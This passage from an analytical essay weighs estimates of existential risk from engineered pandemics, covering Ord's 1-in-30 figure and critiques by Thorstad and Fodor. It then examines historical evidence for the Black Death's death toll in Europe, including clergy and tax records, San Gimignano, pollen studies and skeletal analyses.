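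World averages can also hide regional disasters. *Plague and lethal epidemics in the preindustrial world* reports that the plague of 1623–1632 killed 30 to 35 per cent of the people of northern Italy. If a region with 1 per cent of humanity loses a third of its people, the world loses only a third of 1 per cent, too little to show on Muehlhauser's charts even if the region never recovers. Using world averages is partly justified for his purposes, since a disaster that leaves most of the world untouched is unlikely to end industrial civilisation. But many regions could collapse while world averages stay flat, and those collapses might show how much loss a society can take.

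### Later work on thresholds

Later writers have not agreed on a better number, partly because they disagree about definitions. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that one proposal counts a disaster with 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe, while the Global Challenges Foundation requires the death of 10 per cent of humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use no death toll and define irreversible collapse as the permanent loss of people's capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. This definition fits the concept better but is much harder to measure.

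The threshold for extinction is probably far higher than the one Muehlhauser has in mind. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Luisa Rodriguez considers a catastrophe that kills half of humanity without major damage to infrastructure or the climate. She thinks humanity would be exceedingly unlikely to go extinct within about a generation, even though food, water and power systems might collapse.

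*Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* proposes replacing a single threshold with a range of possible ones, each with its own probability. To use invented figures, there might be a 2 per cent chance that losing 15 per cent of humanity would be enough for permanent collapse, and a 20 per cent chance that losing half would be. This gives a risk for each size of disaster, so nobody has to claim that civilisation would survive a loss of 14 per cent but not one of 16 per cent. Muehlhauser's 15 per cent makes most sense as a guess about where that risk stops being negligible.

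*Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold* (Baum, 2018) shows how little is known even about asteroid impacts, probably the best understood global risk. The main uncertainty is what would happen to the survivors. Baum argues that this uncertainty is a reason to do more to prevent impacts, and to give disasters that leave survivors a similar priority to those that cause extinction.

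## The view that engineered pandemics could exceed anything in the record

Ord expects civilisation to survive even a worldwide Black Death. Yet he puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30, more than 300 times his figure for natural pandemics. Both beliefs can be right only if we can learn very little from past epidemics about pandemics that people cause.

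Ord thinks past pandemics do not show how deadly an engineered one could be, or how often to expect disasters of a given size. Natural selection shaped the diseases in the record, and it does not favour killing for its own sake, so the worst natural death toll need not be the worst possible. Our species' survival for 2,000 centuries is evidence only about dangers that were present all along, and nobody could engineer a pathogen's genes before the 1970s. If the risk were 1 in 30 per century, as Ord estimates, and spread evenly, we would still have about a 98% chance of surviving the first fifty years of genetic engineering, so our survival so far is hardly any evidence against his estimate.

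The historical record sets no upper limit on how deadly an engineered pandemic could be. That removes a reason for comfort, but it doesn't show that anyone could cause something worse than past pandemics, so Ord needs positive grounds for thinking so. He cites advancing biotechnology, laboratory accidents, state weapons programmes and wider access to the technology. In Part 13 of *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad argues that these do not justify Ord's estimate of 1 in 30.

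### Biotechnology and laboratory accidents

The Human Genome Project took 13 years and $500 million to read the human genome. Ord writes that fifteen years later, a laboratory could do the same within an hour for under $1,000. He sees "no fundamental laws blocking further developments". Thorstad accepts all this but asks how it supports an estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe.

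Progress also helps the people trying to stop pandemics. Vasco Grilo, who reposted *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* on a forum for effective altruists, says in the comments on the essay that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the net effect is not obvious, though he guesses that risk will rise. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord recalls that the fastest vaccine before COVID-19 took ten years to develop, whereas several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within one. He is also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and tests that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen in waste water, since both would work against natural and engineered diseases. But he considers spending to prepare for future pandemics disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. He calls the overall change in pandemic risk since his book "mixed".

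Laboratory accidents have a longer record. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock escaped through a badly maintained pipe at a British laboratory, and it leaked again two weeks after the laboratory renewed its licence. Wiblin and colleagues list other cases from Ord's book, including three plague-infected mice that went missing from a university in New Jersey in 2005. Ord concludes that even the highest safety level is not good enough for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic on the scale of 1918 or worse.

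Thorstad objects that a pandemic on the scale of 1918 would not be an existential catastrophe. He cites a thousand-page review that the US government commissioned in 2014 on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen to learn how it might become more dangerous. He says the review did not mention existential risk. The largest death toll it modelled was 80 million, or about 1 per cent of people alive today, whereas the Black Death killed roughly a tenth of the world's population.

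The largest toll in a government review depends on which scenarios the analysts chose to model, so it doesn't set an upper limit any more than the largest toll in history does. Still, it is some evidence of what specialists thought plausible enough to study. Ord seems to agree with Thorstad about accidents more than his book suggests. In the interview with Wiblin and Koehler, he said that little of the 1 in 30 risk comes from gain-of-function research, because the altered strains are not very different from natural ones.

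In 2024, however, Ord named such research among the sources of extreme pandemics that had worried him most, and said that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. These statements are compatible if an extreme pandemic can kill tens of millions of people without threatening humanity's future. In that case, the accidents support making laboratories safer much more strongly than they support Ord's estimate.

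### Past weapons programmes

Ord traces biological warfare back to Asia Minor in the thirteenth century BCE. His history includes the Black Death, which the Mongol army besieging Caffa may have spread on purpose. Japan used plague against China during the Second World War. According to Wiblin and colleagues, a treaty against biological weapons inspired the Japanese programme, because weapons that other powers wanted to outlaw seemed worth having.

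The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme. By Ord's account, it employed 9,000 scientists at its height, in more than a dozen secret laboratories, and reportedly built up over 20 tons of smallpox and plague. It continued for many years after the Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. In 2020 the treaty organisation had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

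Thorstad complains that Ord describes how big the Soviet programme was but not how far it fell short. He quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that in twenty years the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a war, "or even a battle". This correction is useful, but it concerns only military value. Armies want weapons they can control, and a programme could produce nothing of military use while still endangering a great many people.

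Two readers raised other doubts in the comments. One, writing as Larks, said that the most dangerous work was presumably also the most secret. The expert had made a similar caveat, but secrecy can hide failures as well as successes. The other, Steven Byrnes, said that a weapons programme with the science of 1985 is a poor guide to one with the science of 2085. That seems right, but it means that the Soviet programme offers little evidence for or against Ord's estimate.

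The programme is better evidence about motives. It shows that a government may spend heavily on biological weapons even after promising not to, but not that any government wants to endanger everyone, including its own people. Ord says there is no evidence that anyone has deliberately tried to create a pathogen that threatened all of humanity, but he thinks the logic of deterrence could push states towards doing so. Thorstad replies that states already have a more targeted deterrent in nuclear weapons, and that Ord's claim needs more than a sentence of support.

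Some governments may still have biological weapons programmes. *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, an essay in a personal newsletter, recounts that states publicly accused one another of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention at every review conference from 1986 to 2001. At the last of these, the United States accused Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria. Such accusations can be wrong. Inspectors found no active programme in Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

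### Wider access

Ord guesses that small groups account for more of the risk over the century than states do. Small groups have far fewer resources than an army, but a few of them might want to kill everyone, and he expects more and more people to gain the necessary skills. He points to two recent breakthroughs in genetics that students were using within a year or two. As the number of people with access to a technique grows, so does the chance that one of them is malicious.

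Suppose that one person in ten million would cause a worldwide catastrophe if they could. The chance of finding at least one such person is 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 leading scientists and about 63 per cent among ten million trained people. These figures are invented, but they show why Ord worries about access even though he thinks the motive is extremely rare.

Ord's main example of the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed more than 20 people with chemical weapons in the 1990s and tried and failed to use anthrax. Ord says the cult wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad says this is false and that the research on the cult makes this clear. He adds that the example would not help much even if it were true, because Ord has to show that such groups will become able to cause an existential catastrophe. The calculation about ten million people has the same gap, because it counts people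 with both the technique and the motive and assumes that the technique would be enough to cause such a catastrophe.

Many specialists doubt that an engineered pandemic would be worse than any in the historical record. Thorstad quotes Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who call it a myth that terrorists seek biological weapons to cause mass casualties. They expect a real attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than in commonly described scenarios. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why attacks are so rare. They told her that biological weapons are difficult to make, and her article suggests that near-term AI may change this less than people think.

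The rarity of attacks is stronger evidence than the absence of an extinction. If many people had both the wish and the ability to cause mass death, we would expect to have seen a number of smaller attacks by now, and we have seen very few. But this is evidence only about the abilities people have had so far. Byrnes argues similarly that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have direct evidence of this yet.

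### Fodor's alternative estimate

Ord does not show how he reached 1 in 30. He writes that his estimates "aren't simply an encapsulation of the information and argumentation" in his chapters, because he knows more than he could fit into a few pages. James Fodor (2020) finds this unsatisfactory in a book of over 400 pages, since it leaves readers with no way to check the number. In his *Critical review of The Precipice*, he sets out a calculation of his own, in which five things must all happen within a century for an engineered pandemic to cause human extinction:

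1. A pathogen that could cause extinction must be biologically possible (1 per cent).
2. It must become technically feasible to create it (10 per cent).
3. Some person or organisation must produce and release it (20 per cent).
4. Public policy must fail in every major country (10 per cent).
5. Medicine must fail to respond in time (10 per cent).

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met, so he multiplies them:

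0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million

Fodor calculates that Ord's estimate is roughly 10,000 times as high as his own. He warns readers not to take his figures very seriously, because he doesn't think anyone knows enough to make sensible estimates, and he offers them mainly to show where he disagrees.

His method is more open than Ord's, but multiplying five guesses also multiplies their errors. If each probability were three times as high, the answer would be about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 500,000. The last two probabilities look particularly low. If every major government had already failed to contain a pandemic, the world would probably also struggle to develop and distribute a vaccine, so 10 per cent seems optimistic for the final step.

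The first probability matters most, and history does little to support it. If the worst natural diseases don't set a limit on how deadly a pathogen can be, we can't infer from them that a deadlier one is 99 per cent likely to be impossible. But someone who was certain that such a pathogen could exist and accepted the rest of Fodor's figures would get a risk of 2 in 10,000, which is far below 1 in 30.

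### Catastrophes short of extinction

Ord's and Fodor's estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, by a researcher who writes as MichaelA, notes that Ord's figures include permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Fodor estimated only the risk of extinction.

This reply is fair, but it fits poorly with Ord's reading of the Black Death. To account for the whole gap between Ord's estimate and Fodor's, permanent collapse or dystopia would have to be more than 16,000 times as likely as Fodor thinks extinction is. Yet if Ord is right that civilisation would survive a worldwide Black Death, a pandemic would have to be much deadlier than that before permanent collapse became likely. Someone who shares Beckstead's doubts about recovery can attribute more of Ord's 1 in 30 to disasters that leave many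 survivors.

Ord also says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. MichaelA admires the book but finds this surprisingly precise for the subject, and thinks people may reasonably be unsure even of the order of magnitude.

If the errors are that large, comparing many risks creates a further problem. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) describes the "optimizer's curse", a tendency to overestimate whatever comes top of a ranking. It arises because overestimated threats tend to rise up the list while underestimated ones tend to drop out of sight. Suppose one threat has a true probability of 1 per cent and another of 0.25 per cent. A researcher who judges the first about correctly but overestimates the second eightfold will put the second at 2 per cent and rank it first.

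To see how large the effect might be, titotal simulated a researcher who assesses 100 threats, most of them very unlikely, and whose estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth about two thirds of the time. In the median run, the researcher overestimated the top threat by a factor of about 60,000. The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check, including how the true risks are distributed, and titotal says it could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction. It also applies to the top threat, which on Ord's list is AI rather than engineered pandemics. The simulation is a reason to distrust high estimates for poorly understood risks, but we can't use it to work out how far to reduce the estimate for engineered pandemics. titotal doesn't conclude that we should ignore such threats, since a threat can be worth preventing even if it wouldn't kill everyone.

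### How much weight to give the experts

Thorstad says that "most experts are deeply skeptical" of Ord's claim, and that Ord therefore needs especially strong arguments. A reader, ClimateDoc, checked an earlier essay in the series and found that its evidence for expert skepticism was two papers, with seven authors between them, and a panel of four experts. Thorstad called his statement about experts uncontroversial. Another reader, JWS, who generally admires Thorstad's work, replied that Thorstad might well be right but had not provided evidence to match his confidence.

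JWS also pointed to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters estimated various risks and then tried to change one another's minds. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, lowered their median estimate of biological existential risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, while specialists raised theirs from 0.7 to 1 per cent. Thorstad had mentioned only the superforecasters. JWS doubts that the specialists' 1 per cent is far enough below Ord's 3.3 per cent to count as deep scepticism.

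However, the specialists in the tournament may not be typical. Grilo notes that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and people who worry about existential risk are probably more likely to attend one. Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and spent 13 years on a biological advisory board in an EU country, sided with Thorstad in the discussion. He thinks research on dangerous pathogens raises the risk more than it lowers it. Jeff Kaufman, who takes the threat of engineered pandemics seriously, agreed that much of this research has probably made us less safe.

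Many specialists therefore seem to doubt mass-casualty scenarios, but nobody in this exchange established what most of them think. Some of the disagreement may also arise because people are considering different periods. A laboratory scientist who knows how hard it is to make a biological weapon today has good evidence about the next few years, but weaker evidence about the 2080s, which Ord's century-long estimate includes.

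### The burden of proof

Despite the gap between their estimates, the two sides agree on a lot. Thorstad accepts that dangerous pathogens have escaped from laboratories, that biotechnology is advancing quickly, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no effective way to check whether states comply. He also agrees with most of Ord's criticisms of current safeguards. A pandemic that killed 80 million people would be among the worst disasters in history, so someone could want safer laboratories and a stronger treaty without believing that the chance of existential catastrophe is 1 in 30.

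There is disagreement about how much argument it takes to support an estimate as high as Ord's. Thorstad thinks the burden of proof falls on Ord, because most events have a negligible chance of ending civilisation and "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". A reader called calebp objected that Thorstad had not offered his own estimate, but later decided that asking for one was too much. A critic can show that an argument fails to support its conclusion without knowing the right answer.

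Whether Ord's four reasons justify an estimate of 1 in 30 depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 1 in a million would need evidence about 34,000 times more likely to appear if the danger were real than if it were not. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 would need a ratio of only about 3.4. Ord's reasons might plausibly provide a ratio of three or four, but nowhere near 34,000.

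Thorstad would start with a low estimate of the risk because so few events of any kind have come close to ending humanity. Byrnes would reply that those events took place before anyone could engineer a pathogen. Both points are reasonable, and the Black Death doesn't help much in choosing between them because it happened centuries before that technology existed.

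## How many people died in Europe

Ord, Thorstad and Muehlhauser all draw lessons from how many people the Black Death killed, but medieval states kept no registers of deaths. Historians work from records that officials made for other reasons, mostly to collect money or fill church posts. Their estimates of Europe's loss usually fall between 30 and 60 per cent of the population. If about 80 million Europeans were alive in 1346, as the historian Ole Benedictow estimates, between 24 million and 48 million died.

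The basic method is to compare lists of the same group of people made before and after the plague. Historians work out what share had gone, then subtract those who moved away or died of something else. They adjust for people the lists left out, such as young children, and finally extrapolate to places where no lists survive, which is most of Europe.

### Priests, taxpayers and tenants

When a parish priest died or left, the bishop appointed a successor and the appointment was recorded in a register. Dattani describes how historians have counted these appointments in English dioceses such as York, Winchester, Coventry and Lincoln, with results that suggest a death rate of 40 to 73 per cent among priests. The counts overstate deaths where priests resigned or fled, and understate them where a priest and his successor both died before anyone updated the register. Priests also faced different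 risks from their parishioners. They ate better, but they tended to be older, visited the sick, and often lived beside grain stores that attracted rats.

Estimating the overall death rate from records of particular groups requires judgement about how their risk differed from everyone else's. In 1948 the historian Josiah Russell found that 30 to 40 per cent of the English clergy had died. He thought priests ran an unusually high risk, so he also used the inquests that the Crown held when great landowners died, which gave a death rate of about 24 per cent. He settled on 20 per cent for England as a whole. Later historians objected that the rich could leave infected areas and pay for better nursing, and most estimates since have been much higher.

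Tax and rent lists cover more people, but they usually name only the heads of households, who were mostly men. To estimate the population, historians multiply the number of households by an assumed average size. The lists also omit nobles, clergy, young children, tax evaders and the very poor. A tax list understates the toll if the poor died at a higher rate than their neighbours, and overstates it if survivors hid from the collector or moved to another town.

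In England, manorial records are often better. A peasant's heir had to pay the lord a fee to take over the holding, so the manor court's clerk had a reason to record the death itself. Roughly nine in ten English people lived in the countryside, and studies of these records have found much higher death rates than Russell found among landowners. But the records mainly cover tenants and contain little about wives, children, servants and landless labourers.

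This gap can greatly change the estimated death toll. Suppose that tenants make up a quarter of a village and 45 per cent of them die. If everyone else dies at the same rate, the village loses 45 per cent of its people, but if 60 per cent of the others die, it loses 56 per cent. Dattani gives reasons, based on modern plague, to expect higher losses among women and children. Both groups spent more time indoors near rats, women did most of the nursing, and pregnant women who catch plague very often miscarry or die. No medieval record shows how much to adjust for this.

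A count of graves doesn't give a death rate unless we know how many people were alive, so cemeteries are more useful for finding out who died. Broken pottery offers another check on the population. In 2016 the archaeologist Carenza Lewis compared pottery from before and after the plague in small pits dug in more than 50 villages and towns in eastern England. The number of pits with pottery fell by 45 per cent overall and by 65 per cent in Norfolk, though a tenth of the settlements showed no fall. Pottery styles change slowly, so the decline also reflects later plagues and people moving away.

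### San Gimignano before and after the plague

The Tuscan town of San Gimignano has one of the best sets of records in Europe. In 1350, two years after plague reached Tuscany, its government listed everyone in the town and the surrounding countryside who owed salt tax, to enforce its salt monopoly. Only children under seven were exempt. Historians compare this list with a tax list from 1332, and the American historian John Aberth concludes that 52 per cent of the people died, while Benedictow puts the figure at 60 per cent.

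Alfani and Ammannati (2014), in *Economic inequality and poverty in the very long run*, give a population of 11,479 for 1332 and 3,997 for 1350. The calculation is then:

1 − 3,997 / 11,479 = 65 per cent

This is higher than either historian's estimate, so Aberth and Benedictow must have used different totals or allowed for people missing from the second list. Out of 11,479 people, a 52 per cent loss would leave about 5,510 alive in 1350 and a 60 per cent loss would leave about 4,590, a difference of roughly 900.

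A salt tax list could easily miss one person in five. The tax was expensive, so a family might say that a child of eight was six, or leave out its servants, and people who worked in Florence could buy their salt there. If the list of 3,997 people missed one in five, the true population was about 5,000 and the loss was 56 per cent.

Estimates of the death toll also depend on household size. Alfani and Ammannati calculate some of their population figures by assuming 4.643 people per household, an average from Florentine tax data for around 1450 and 1500. If two lists both count households and the average size stays the same, any multiplier gives the same percentage loss. But plague shrank some households, while others took in orphans or merged. Suppose a town goes from 1,000 households of five people to 500 households. It has lost 50 per cent of its people if the remaining households still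 have five members, but 60 per cent if they have four.

The comparison also assumes that San Gimignano's population stayed the same for the 16 years between the first list and the plague. The table drops this assumption by varying the population in 1348 while keeping the number of survivors fixed.

| Change in population, 1332 to 1348 | Loss if 5,510 survived | Loss if 4,590 survived |
|---|---|---|
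| Grew by a tenth | 56% | 64% |
| No change | 52% | 60% |
| Fell by a tenth | 47% | 56% |

By Alfani and Ammannati's figures, San Gimignano had grown by about 14 per cent since the late thirteenth century. But the University of Oregon's *The Human Cost of Plague* finds from tax censuses that Prato, another Tuscan town, had started to shrink before 1348. If San Gimignano had also started to shrink by then, Aberth's figure would drop below half.

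San Gimignano may also have suffered more than its neighbours. Alfani and Ammannati's figures show that Prato's population fell by 38 per cent, from 10,559 in 1339 to 6,504 in 1372, and that nearby Poggibonsi's fell by 47 per cent between 1338 and 1371. Both periods include a second wave of plague in the early 1360s, so we would expect larger losses than in San Gimignano. Newcomers may have replaced some of the dead in the two decades after the Black Death. Even so, it would be unsafe to apply San Gimignano's death rate to all of Tuscany, let alone to Hungary or Scotland.

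### Estimates for the whole continent

Philip Ziegler's *The Black Death* (1969) estimated that England had 4.2 million people before the plague and lost between 34 and 45 per cent of them. Ziegler extended this estimate to Europe and suggested that about one person in three had died. He admitted that nobody could prove this figure, but thought it could not be far wrong.

In 2019 the economists Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama estimated that the Black Death killed 38.75 per cent of people in western Europe. They used death rates that the statistician George Christakos and his colleagues had compiled for more than a hundred cities. The decimals come from averaging, and the true figure could be several points higher or lower. The estimate covers only the half of the continent with the best records, and its data come from towns, where a minority of people lived.

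In a 2021 book, Aberth estimates that the Black Death killed 51 to 58 per cent of Europeans. Benedictow uses much the same kinds of local records but infers higher losses from them, as at San Gimignano. In the first edition of his history of the Black Death, he estimated that 60 per cent of Europeans died. The New York Times (2022) reports that he raised this to 65 per cent in the 2021 edition.

Benedictow has collected more evidence than anyone else. In the early 1960s, Bowsky found almost no recent research on the plague even in Italy's major cities (*The Impact of the Black Death*). The first edition of Benedictow's book drew on about 190 local studies, and he had about 300 by the time he wrote *How Many People Died in the Black Death?* (2023), a chapter of the new edition. He describes his earlier estimate of 60 per cent as "cautious and on the low side", and says that older estimates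 of a quarter or a third had little evidence behind them. But he also writes that only England has a sound national death rate, and that even this rate covers only the countryside.

More local studies make the average more precise but not representative of Europe. Most of the data come from what are now Italy, England, Spain, France and Germany, which were more urban than the rest of Europe. Historians may also be more likely to study a town whose records clearly show the plague than one where little seems to have happened. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a place that lost its clerks might have left no records.

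The biology of plague is another reason to be wary of the highest estimates. The share of a population that plague kills cannot exceed the share of infected people it kills, so a loss of 65 per cent would require very widespread infection with a disease deadlier than untreated bubonic plague usually is today. That seems more plausible for a single town than for Europe's 80 million people.

Historians could agree about every surviving document and still disagree widely about Europe's total death rate, because the total also depends on places without records. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of Europeans lived in well-documented regions and that 55 per cent of them died. If the other half died at the same rate, the total is 55 per cent. If 20 per cent of the other half died, the total is 37.5 per cent, close to the figure that Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama reached.

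### What pollen can measure

Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, used pollen as evidence that did not depend on documents. Plants release pollen every year, and some of it sinks into the mud of lakes and bogs, where it can last for centuries. Researchers drill out a column of mud, date its layers by radiocarbon, and count the grains of each type in each layer. Medieval farming needed a lot of labour, so if half the farmers in a region died, we would expect less pollen from wheat, rye and barley. Shrubs and pioneer trees such as birch would appear on the abandoned fields within five to ten years, and mature woodland decades later.

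The team gathered 1,634 pollen samples from 261 sites in 19 modern countries, covering the years 1250 to 1450. They sorted the plants into four groups: cereals, plants typical of pasture, trees and shrubs that return quickly, and trees that return slowly. Since a bog beside a wheat field collects far more cereal pollen than one in a forest, they put every site on the same scale. For each plant at each site, they calculated:

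standardised value = (share of pollen in the sample − the site's average share) / standard deviation

They then grouped the sites into 21 regions and compared the average for 1250–1350 with that for 1351–1450. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they redrew their samples at random 10,000 times and measured how much the result varied.

They first tried the method on two countries whose histories were already fairly clear. Earlier research had found that farming shrank in the uplands of southern Sweden after the plague, while Poland's economy grew during the fourteenth century. The pollen matched both trends, as did the amounts each country paid in Peter's pence, a tax to the pope.

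The results varied widely across Europe. According to The New York Times, seven of the 21 regions changed catastrophically. Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia and France, south-western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In central Italy, woodland spread over old fields. In south-western Germany, pasture replaced crops, as we might expect if too few people were left to plough. But in an article republished by Gavi, the vaccine alliance, members of the team write that they found no discernible decline in Catalonia or Czechia, and that farming expanded in Poland, the Baltic countries and central Spain. Ireland also showed growth.

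Izdebski and colleagues conclude that the Black Death devastated some regions and had little or no effect on others. If they are right, historians cannot use the death rate in a well-documented region to estimate the rate elsewhere. The team found no simple explanation for the pattern. Population density did not account for it, and they suspect that climate, trade, living conditions and the local rats and fleas all played a part.

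Adam Izdebski told The New York Times that "we cannot any longer say that it killed half of Europe". His team did not offer a new total because nobody can convert a change in pollen into a number of deaths. The seven devastated regions are a third of those studied, but they may have held more or less than a third of the people.

### Objections to the pollen study

Aberth told the newspaper that the study had not changed his view that about half of Europeans died. He doubts that plague could have ravaged one region and spared its neighbour, because trade, travel and migration closely connected the regions of medieval Europe. He also suggests that farmland might have stayed in use because immigrants moved in to replace the dead.

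Izdebski replied that the documented migrations were too small to replace half of a region's population. He also asked where hundreds of thousands of migrants could have come from if half the people had died everywhere. This is a good answer to the idea that immigration hid equally high mortality everywhere. It is less convincing for a small region next to a populous one, because the small region might have needed far fewer newcomers.

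Aberth's point about trade is harder to judge. Close contact makes it likely that plague reached most regions, but not that it killed the same share of people in each. Izdebski and colleagues point to areas of north-western Italy that, like Milan, did not import grain by sea and largely escaped the plague. The historian Monica Green speculates instead that the results are uneven because two strains of the bacterium were circulating, one more destructive than the other. Ancient DNA hints at more than one strain, but the pollen team did not test the idea.

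Cultivated land also need not shrink as fast as the population. In a Malthusian economy, survivors can farm more land each and may eat better than before. Izdebski and colleagues accept that this happens to some extent, but reply that the area under crops fell significantly in England after heavy population losses, even though English farming was unusually commercial and adaptable. They expect the area to have fallen further in poorer regions, where farmers produced little more than they ate.

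Comparing century averages can also hide losses in places where farming was expanding before the plague. Suppose a region's cropland grew steadily from 60 units in 1250 to 120 in 1350, then fell to 60 and climbed back to 120 by 1450. Each century would average 90, so the comparison would show no change even though half the farmland had gone out of use. This could happen in places like Poland and the Baltic countries, where settlers were clearing new land.

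The team partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with shorter periods, which would reveal a sudden drop of this kind. When they compared the 50 years before the plague with the 50 years after, cereals moved in the same direction as in the main analysis in 20 of 21 regions. With periods of about 25 years, they did so in 16 of 19. But the records have an average resolution of only 58 years, so many sites can have contributed little to the shortest comparison. A complete recovery within a century is also unlikely, especially since plague kept coming back. The example is a reason to doubt that farming in Poland proves few people died there, but a European average of 60 per cent would require large hidden losses in many regions at once.

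Even in the regions that seem to have suffered most, some of the decline in pollen may be due to the later plague of the early 1360s. If so, the first wave killed fewer people there than the pollen suggests.

The study's biggest weakness is that it has almost no data from the places where historians have the best documents. The team found at most one isolated site each for central and northern England and for the Low Countries, and excluded them because one site is too few for statistics. The University of Reading reports that the study's pollen from Devon, in south-west England, showed some increase in grazing but no dramatic change to the countryside. Yet most historians think England lost around half its people. Either Devon had relatively few deaths, or a region could suffer very heavy losses without much effect on its pollen. If the second is true, the lack of change in other regions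 is weaker evidence of low mortality than it seems.

Other researchers have found independent support for a smaller or more uneven toll. Sharon DeWitte, a biological anthropologist, told The New York Times that skeletons from London showed signs of only a modest toll. Joris Roosen, a historian, studied an inheritance tax in Hainaut, in what is now Belgium. Payments rose during the Black Death, but rose just as much or more in several later outbreaks. This may mean that the first wave was mild in Hainaut, that later ones were severe, or both.

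The pollen study has probably made the highest continental averages less believable, but it does not show which lower figure to adopt. Opinion has not changed much. The University of York's *The Black Death's counterintuitive effect* (2026), which describes new research on pollen and plant diversity, still puts Europe's loss at between a third and a half of its population.

If the death toll was uneven, that would also strengthen the objection that Europe's recovery is weak evidence about a worldwide disaster, because the regions that lost half their people would have had neighbours that lost fewer. Those regions would still be good examples of societies that survived such a loss.

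### The age and health of the victims

Recovery may be harder for a society that loses half its workers than for one that loses the same number of elderly people. *Young Adults Were Hit Especially Hard by the Black Death, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study by Emilia Franklin, John Robb and Piers Mitchell of the ages of plague victims from mass graves at Hereford Cathedral in England, where earlier DNA tests had confirmed plague. The team compared 73 adults from Hereford with 317 adults from three cemeteries in Newcastle, North Yorkshire and south Wales that went out of use before the Black Death. They chose older cemeteries because later ones mix plague victims with people who died of other causes.

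People aged 15 to 24 made up 34.2 per cent of the adult plague burials, compared with 18.3 per cent in the earlier cemeteries. The share aged 25 to 34 was also higher, at 41.1 per cent against 33.1 per cent. Every older age group made up a smaller share of the plague burials than of the earlier ones. The three earlier cemeteries were similar, with 17 to 20 per cent of adults in the youngest group, so an unusual comparison group probably does not explain the result.

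These are shares of the dead, however, not death rates. Suppose three in ten adults in a town are aged 15 to 24. In an ordinary year they die at a lower rate than older adults, so they fill fewer than three in ten adult graves. If plague kills half of every age group, they will fill three in ten plague graves. With 73 skeletons, the difference between 30 per cent and Hereford's 34.2 per cent is about three people. The Hereford graves could therefore come from a plague that killed young and old adults at the same rate.

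The researchers caution that Hereford may simply have had many young adults in the 1340s, partly because the Great Famine of 1315–1317 had killed people who would have been older by then. They also suggest that young people were poorer and more exposed to infection. Either way, many of the dead were in their most productive years, which fits the labour shortages that followed.

Research on London has concentrated on *frailty*, a person's underlying risk of dying compared with others of the same age. Skeletal signs of poor health include small holes in the roofs of the eye sockets, unusually short thigh bones, and grooves in the tooth enamel, which childhood illness or hunger can leave. *Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London* (Godde, DeWitte and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings that people with such signs were more likely to die in the Black Death.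 Londoners of African heritage also seem to have faced a higher risk, perhaps because they were marginalised. At Hereford, people with enamel grooves were also more common in the mass graves than researchers had expected.

The famine may again be part of the reason. It probably killed many frail people, so its survivors were tougher than average. Londoners born afterwards had not lived through it, and more of them may have been frail when plague arrived. If so, London's losses depended partly on a famine thirty years earlier, and a city with a different history might have lost a different share of its people.

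The evidence on who was most likely to die is mixed. Godde and colleagues note that studies of how age affected the risk of death contradict each other, perhaps because they estimated ages in different ways. In seventeenth-century Italy, people with few signs of frailty were more likely to die of plague. Skeletons show no clear difference in risk between men and women. Written records from the Netherlands between 1349 and 1450 suggest that women were at higher risk, as do tombstones from 1338 and 1339 in Kyrgyzstan. English records suggest that more men died in the plague of 1361.

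If the Black Death had killed mainly frail people, the survivors and their children might look noticeably healthier. Robb, Dittmar and Inskip (2025), in *More continuity than change following the Black Death epidemic in medieval Cambridge*, examined 18 measures of health and lifestyle in 336 adults who lived between 940 and 1561. They accept that about half of England's people died, but found no dramatic change in the skeletons that they could attribute directly to the plague.

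Genetic evidence gives a similar result. Some researchers have proposed that people with particular immune genes were more likely to survive the plague. *Genetic history of Cambridgeshire before and after the Black Death* tests whether one important group of these genes became less varied afterwards, as it might have if only people with certain versions had survived. The study found no such change, though its genomes were incomplete and it could have missed a small effect. The plague seems to have been somewhat more dangerous for people in poor health, but it also killed many healthy people, so we can't dismiss much of the toll as deaths that would have happened within a few years anyway.

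### What would narrow the range

Pollen from central and northern England would help most, because researchers could compare it with manorial records from the same places. If the pollen showed little change where the records show that half the tenants died, we would know that a catastrophe can leave little trace in pollen. If it showed a sharp decline, the growth of farming in Poland and central Spain would become much better evidence that few people died there. The Low Countries could provide a second test. The samples would need to be close enough together in time to separate the Black Death from the plague of the 1360s, which is possible in some lakes because a visible layer of mud settles there each year.

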